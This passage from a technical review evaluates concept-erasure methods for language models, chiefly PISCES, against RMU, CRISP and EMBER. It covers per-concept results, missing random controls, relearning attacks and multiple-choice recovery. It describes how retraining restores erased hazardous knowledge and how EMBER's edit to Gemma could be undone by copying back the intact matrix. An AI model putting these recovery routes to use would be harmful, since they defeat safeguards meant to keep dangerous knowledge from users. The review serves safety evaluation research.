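| Guns | 17 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 64.5 | 84.9 |
| Gambling | 8 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 88.8 | 92.0 |
| Republic of Ireland | 6 | 1.00 | 10.7 | 88.6 | 98.9 |
| Baseball | 13 | 1.00 | 13.6 | 94.4 | 99.8 |
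| Cannabis | 13 | 0.85 | 20.5 | 62.5 | 96.0 |
| Culture of Greece | 8 | 1.00 | 27.2 | 88.3 | 101.2 |
| Uranium | 7 | 0.00 | 36.8 | 91.8 | 100.0 |
| Pornography | 5 | 0.00 | 40.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 |

Results vary so much between concepts that the published confidence intervals are too narrow to predict how PISCES would do on a new one, because they reflect the number of questions rather than the number of concepts. Treating the eleven concepts as the sample gives an average accuracy of 16%, plus or minus about 9 points.

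PISCES also does worse on the sensitive subjects, which people would most want to erase. Average accuracy after erasure is 23% for those five subjects and 10% for the other six. Erasing guns, the paper's motivating example, harms the model's other abilities the most. Accuracy on guns falls to 8%, but the model also loses over a third of its accuracy on similar subjects and 15% of its MMLU score.

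Gur-Arieh and colleagues traced part of the variation to the features. The more closely the features matched the concept, the lower the accuracy after erasure (correlation −0.72, p = 0.01). None of the features for uranium matched it, and a typical one had "nuclear", "radioactive" and "isotope" among its top tokens. MMLU scores were lower when there were more features (correlation −0.64, p = 0.03), which the researchers think is due to reconstruction errors adding up. They also rated how clearly each feature's tokens expressed a single idea, but this correlated less strongly with accuracy (−0.51, p = 0.11).

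Both of the stronger correlations depend on very few concepts. Seven of the eleven have a perfect alignment score, and the two with a score of zero, uranium and pornography, produce the whole effect. Among the other nine, the correlation is slightly positive, at about 0.26, and Ancient Rome has the best erasure with only half its features aligned. Leaving out guns weakens the correlation between features and MMLU from −0.64 to about −0.17. PISCES plausibly needs features that match the concept, since it has little else to work with, but these data can't show how erasure improves as alignment rises.

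### No control with random features

The PISCES paper doesn't report a control that applies the same procedure, at the same strength, to randomly chosen features. The edits are large, at least four times a feature's highest original value, so some of the fall in accuracy might come from their size rather than their direction.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained normal SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with SAEs that had some parts held at or near random values. One version, which kept each feature's direction close to a random starting direction, scored 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.72 for the normal SAEs. The test involved, for example, making the model place Paris in Japan while still stating that people there speak French. Interpretability scores were also nearly equal, at 0.87 for this version and 0.90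 for the normal SAEs.

They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of these, although the SAEs reproduced 71% of the data's variation.

This result means that successful editing is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own units of knowledge, but it doesn't mean that PISCES's features are random. The near-random directions still had considerable room to adapt to the data, and when Korznikov and colleagues fixed them completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The editing test also trained a selector to find useful features among tens of thousands, whereas PISCES needs features whose top tokens already name the concept. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

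Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a control closer to the one missing here. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to suppress SAE features linked to hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, then did the same with random features from the same SAEs:

| Suppressed directions | Cybersecurity accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
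| None (original model) | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Selected SAE features | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Selecting the features helped, but random features achieved almost 80% of the reduction, and suppressing the selected ones reduced general knowledge more. At this strength, the model also gave empty responses to about 90% of the cybersecurity prompts with either selected features or random directions. With weaker suppression, random directions did as well as selected features.

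Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report even worse results in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*. They tried to stop three models from revealing memorised names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses by using single SAE features. The private text became clearly less likely in 17 of 36 combinations of model, layer and data type. Only one combination passed when they also required the effect to be at least five times that of random directions of equal size, and the private text to drop in the model's ranking of possible outputs. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, all 20 random SAE features tested suppressed names more than the selected feature did.

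None of these studies tests PISCES, and all differ from it in important ways. Seo and Kim used a diffusion model, which fills in masked text over several rounds. Like Lee and colleagues, they chose features without looking at the tokens those features promote. PISCES still affects similar subjects much less than the target concept, which counts against the idea that it only causes general disruption. This evidence is weaker for guns and cannabis, where PISCES did more damage to similar subjects. Editing random features in the same MLP vectors, with the same μ, would show how much of that damage comes from the size of the edit alone.

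## Whether the erased knowledge can be recovered

A low score right after an edit may mean that the knowledge is gone from the weights, or that the model still holds it but fails to produce it. The difference matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because anyone can then train the model further and may bring the knowledge back.

### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that looks for hidden knowledge. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose that a method has removed the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. The edited weights should then look no different from those that the method would have produced if the true year had been 1949. If U(θ) stands for the edited weights and Y for the answer, the two should share no information:

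I(U(θ); Y) = 0

This is hard to calculate for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger test whether an attacker can recover the answers. They apply the erasure method to a list of facts, none of which helps anyone guess the others, and split the list into two parts, T and V. The attacker fine-tunes the edited model on the facts in T and then asks it about the facts in V. Since T contains no clues about V, any accuracy regained on V must come from information that was still in the weights. The erasure method may hide all the facts in much the same way, in which case training the model to answer questions about T can also undo the hiding for V.

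Deeb and Roger tried this on Llama 3 8B with RMU and two other fine-tuning methods. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, answers to general exam questions and answers to questions about hazardous subjects. Retraining brought accuracy on V back to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. They also checked the test on a case where they knew the knowledge was still there. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by training only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

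The test is better at detecting hidden knowledge than at proving that knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger expect that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T would fail to recover V even though the information was still in the weights.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues adapted the test to whole concepts. For each concept they collected its Wikipedia article, articles on related subjects and a long encyclopedia-style text by GPT-4o. They split this material into sentences and removed any that might give away an answer to a test question, using two filters:

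- A sentence-embedding model compared each sentence with the test answers. The researchers dropped a sentence if its similarity to any answer was 0.34 or higher.
- A question-answering model looked for an answer to each test question in the sentence. They dropped the sentence if the model found one with a confidence of 0.3 or higher.

They then checked 5% of the remaining paragraphs by hand and found no answers. After fine-tuning the edited model on this text, they asked it the open-ended test questions again.

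This version of the test is looser than Deeb and Roger's original. The facts in an article about golf are related, so a sentence about putting greens might help a model guess where the hole is without stating it. Deeb and Roger account for such help by giving the original model the same retraining before comparing it with the edited one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare the retrained edited model with the original model before any retraining, and report no control with a model that never knew the concept. Some of the accuracy they count as recovered may therefore come from new learning or better guessing. This would raise the scores of all the methods, so it affects their ranking less than the scores themselves.

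### How much knowledge comes back

The table shows accuracy on the target concepts as a percentage of the original model's, before and after the retraining. Lower is better.

| Method | Gemma, after erasure | Gemma, after relearning | Llama, after erasure | Llama, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 | 51.5 ± 11.2 | 7.7 | 65.4 ± 6.9 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 79.4 ± 11.0 | 8.3 | 93.2 ± 7.7 |
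| ELM | 15.0 | 85.4 ± 14.1 | 21.2 | 103.1 ± 10.4 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 52.1 ± 15.5 | 24.5 | 100.8 ± 7.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 79.5 ± 11.5 | 73.6 | 102.3 ± 8.9 |

Resistance to relearning is the clearest advantage PISCES has over RMU. On Llama, the two methods score almost the same right after erasure, but PISCES scores 28 points lower after relearning. The gap on Gemma is the same size, and the confidence intervals don't overlap on either model. The abstract's claim of up to 38% greater robustness appears to come from the comparison with ELM on Llama.

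A lot of the knowledge that PISCES erases comes back. The edited Gemma model regains about 43% of the accuracy it had lost, and the Llama model about 63%. After RMU, Gemma regains 74% and Llama 93%.

MEMIT matches PISCES on Gemma, but it also destroyed much of the model's other knowledge. A model this badly damaged may give few correct answers about golf after retraining because it gives few correct answers about anything. On Llama, where MEMIT did much less general damage, all the erased knowledge came back.

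General damage can also make relearning seem to recover more erased knowledge than it does. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model that an unlearning method had badly damaged. Relearning raised its accuracy on the forgotten subject by 17 points, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26% to 55%, so much of the apparent recovery was a repair of the whole model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report only accuracy on the target concept after relearning, not on other subjects, so it is unclear whether the same thing happened in the PISCES experiments.

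The averages again combine very different concepts. These are the results for PISCES on Gemma, as percentages of the original accuracy:

| Concept | After erasure | After relearning | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf | 3.8 | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Baseball | 13.6 | 77.2 | 63.6 |
| Republic of Ireland | 10.7 | 67.8 | 57.1 |
| Guns | 8.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 |
| Culture of Greece | 27.2 | 68.1 | 40.9 |
| Ancient Rome | 2.7 | 40.5 | 37.8 |
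| Harry Potter | 4.5 | 31.8 | 27.3 |
| Gambling | 10.0 | 26.6 | 16.6 |
| Pornography | 40.0 | 53.3 | 13.3 |
| Cannabis | 20.5 | 29.4 | 8.9 |
| Uranium | 36.8 | 42.1 | 5.3 |

Golf looked like one of the best erasures, but relearning brought back over three quarters of the original accuracy. Uranium looked like one of the worst, yet its accuracy barely changed during relearning and ended up far below golf's. Across the eleven concepts, accuracy after erasure has almost no correlation with accuracy after relearning, so a developer can't use the immediate drop to predict how long the erasure will last.

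It isn't clear what makes an erasure last. All the features for golf and for gambling matched their concepts, but the model relearned golf and mostly didn't relearn gambling. Erasure lasted better for the five sensitive subjects than for the other six, with an average of 41% after relearning against 60%. For guns and cannabis, this may be partly because PISCES also damaged knowledge of similar subjects, though the erasure of gambling lasted best of all with little such damage. The retraining text also differed between concepts, and some of it may have been more helpful for relearning.

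Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried adversarial prompts, which had a negligible effect on models edited with PISCES, ELM or RMU.

### Producing an answer and recognising one

All these PISCES results come from open-ended questions, which the model has to answer in its own words. Suslik and colleagues also tested edited models on the same kind of question with four answer options, where guessing gives 25%. Two of the three researchers, Suslik and Geva, had worked on PISCES, so they know the method well, but this isn't an independent replication. The team was also presenting a new method, EMBER, which looks better if older methods do badly.

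They ran PISCES on eight of its original eleven concepts, leaving out Harry Potter, guns and pornography, and searched for new settings. The next table gives absolute accuracy, rather than accuracy relative to the original model, using the settings tuned for open-ended questions. CRISP is the method that suppresses SAE features by fine-tuning.

| Model and method | Concept, open-ended | Concept, multiple-choice | Similar subjects, open-ended |
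|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-2B-it** | | | |
| Original model | 62.0 | 74.2 | 80.8 |
| PISCES | 14.0 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| RMU | 5.8 | 41.5 | 55.0 |
| CRISP | 7.2 | 58.5 | 51.8 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | | | |
| Original model | 74.5 | 86.2 | 78.5 |
| PISCES | 11.0 | 76.0 | 65.0 |
| RMU | 3.5 | 24.2 | 57.5 |
| CRISP | 13.8 | 61.0 | 61.5 |

After PISCES, Llama can rarely produce an answer about the concept, but it still picks the right answer from a set of options about three times out of four. If we count only accuracy above chance, Llama keeps 83% of its ability to recognise answers and 15% of its ability to produce them. Gemma keeps 85% and 23%. RMU reduces Llama's accuracy at picking answers to chance, but leaves Gemma with a third of its above-chance accuracy.

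RMU also beats PISCES on the open-ended questions here, whereas PISCES had a small lead in the 2025 results. The different concepts and settings may explain this. PISCES still preserves more knowledge of similar subjects on both models, so its advantage in specificity seems more reliable than its advantage in efficacy.

The model may recognise erased facts better than it produces them because PISCES pushes it away from the concept's words. That would make it hard for the model to come up with "Dublin" on its own. When the question lists Dublin, Cork, Limerick and Galway, the model only has to choose, and it can use whatever it still knows about Ireland. Neither team tested this explanation.

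Tuning PISCES for multiple-choice questions narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Multiple-choice accuracy falls to 51.5% on Llama and 60.5% on Gemma, still more than twice the level of guessing. This tuning also does considerable damage to other abilities. Open-ended accuracy on similar subjects drops to 40.0% on Llama and 42.0% on Gemma, and Llama's coherence score is 1.66, compared with 1.96 for the original model. Tuning for multiple-choice questions barely changes RMU's multiple-choice accuracy but greatly lowers CRISP's, which falls from 58.5% to 28.7% on Gemma.

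The multiple-choice scores also contradict the "near-chance" description in the survey by Barez and colleagues, since PISCES stayed far above 25% on both models, even with settings tuned for this test. The survey contrasts PISCES with methods that mainly suppress unwanted outputs, whereas Suslik and colleagues count it among those methods. They left it out of their main results because it is meant to stop the model from generating knowledge, and a multiple-choice test is poorly suited to measuring that.

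This is a fair defence of PISCES under its own definition of erasure, and suppressing generation may be enough for a children's chatbot. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the erasure achieved by rival methods superficial because the knowledge remains in the model. By that higher standard, PISCES is superficial too, since the edited Llama model can still use most of the erased knowledge when a question lists the possible answers, without any retraining.

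RMU's low multiple-choice scores don't show that it removes knowledge either. When Suslik and colleagues tested it on a larger set of 18 concepts, RMU cut Llama's multiple-choice accuracy from 84.4% to 22.8%, but relearning raised it to 70%. With CRISP, relearning raised accuracy from 36.9% to 76%. RMU blocks both multiple-choice and open-ended answers until someone retrains the model. PISCES mainly blocks open-ended answers, though in the 2025 tests that block survived retraining better than RMU's.

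### Editing the token embeddings as well

Suslik and colleagues suspect that part of the problem lies in the token embeddings, which PISCES, RMU and CRISP all leave unchanged. Their method, EMBER (EMBedding ERasure), edits the embeddings and can be combined with any of the three.

EMBER starts with 300 sentences about the concept and 300 from unrelated Wikipedia pages. It takes the embeddings of all the tokens in them and looks for directions that small groups of tokens share, such as "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore" and "Voldemort". It does this with sparse matrix factorisation, which approximates each token's embedding e as a weighted sum of shared directions z:

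eₜ ≈ y₁ₜz₁ + y₂ₜz₂ + … + yₖₜzₖ

Each direction keeps only its largest 1% of weights, so it applies to few tokens. EMBER then selects directions whose average weight is at least twice as large for tokens found only in the concept sentences as for tokens found only in the unrelated ones. A language model checks that the selected directions fit the concept. For each affected token, EMBER subtracts their contribution:

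eₜ ← eₜ − δ · Σ yᵢₜzᵢ

The sum covers only the selected directions, and δ sets the strength. Unlike PISCES, EMBER subtracts from the original vector, so it doesn't replace the rest of the vector with an imperfect approximation. The edit changes at most 86 tokens in Gemma and 174 in Llama.

Adding EMBER to PISCES makes the models much worse at recognizing correct answers about the erased concept. With settings tuned for open-ended questions, multiple-choice accuracy on Llama falls from 76.0% to 44.0%, and open-ended accuracy from 11.0% to 6.8%. Open-ended accuracy on similar subjects barely changes, from 65.0% to 64.2%. On Gemma, multiple-choice accuracy falls from 66.8% to 48.0%, while accuracy on similar subjects rises from 60.2% to 70.5%. The rise is possible because Suslik and colleagues retune the combination, which lets PISCES make a gentler edit when EMBER does part of the erasing.

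EMBER helps RMU mainly by limiting relearning. On the 18 concepts, it lowers multiple-choice accuracy after relearning from 70% to 47% on Llama and from 56% to 47% on Gemma. CRISP improves by a similar amount. But EMBER can also weaken RMU's immediate effect. With open-ended tuning on Llama, accuracy on the concept rises from 3.5% to 15.2% for open-ended questions and from 24.2% to 30.0% for multiple choice.

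Suslik and colleagues included a kind of control that the PISCES paper lacks. They took the tokens that EMBER edits and either added random noise to their embeddings or replaced each one with the average embedding. On Llama, the noise left multiple-choice accuracy at 76.9% and the averaging left it at 69.6%, while EMBER alone brought it down to 45.8%. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the edit as well as on which tokens are edited.

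It is less certain that EMBER removes the knowledge. When asked who Hermione is after a combined edit to the embeddings and MLPs, Gemma asks for more context and says that "Who is" is a very general question. The model seems unable to read the name, so its MLPs might still store facts about Hermione that the question no longer retrieves. Retraining would recover little in either case, so the relearning test can't show whether the facts were removed.

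The damage to the embeddings can also affect other text. After Valentine's Day is erased, a Llama model answers normally about the scent of a rose but falls into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. Suslik and colleagues found that such failures mostly involve words closely tied to the concept. They also point out that someone with the weights could undo the edit in Gemma. The original model uses the same matrix to read tokens and to score its output, and EMBER edits only the copy that reads tokens, so the intact matrix could be copied back.

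### Relearning after other methods

Other recent work confirms that retraining undoes most unlearning, and some of it suggests why. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to Llama-3.1-8B, using questions about hazardous cybersecurity. RMU lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining returned it to 54.6%. They found that unlearning mainly changes the few directions along which the model's internal vectors vary most, and that retraining reverses those changes most easily. When they steered unlearning toward the remaining directions, accuracy with their best combination of techniques rose only from 25.9% to 31.6% after retraining, and the method caused almost no loss on MMLU. The retraining text also matters. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports full recovery from a small number of examples related to the forgotten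 subject, but none from unrelated examples. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, the methods that looked best before relearning had the most knowledge return afterwards, much as happened when PISCES erased golf. Keeping the knowledge out from the start may work better. Barez and colleagues describe models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers filtered material on biological threats out of the original training data. These models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material.
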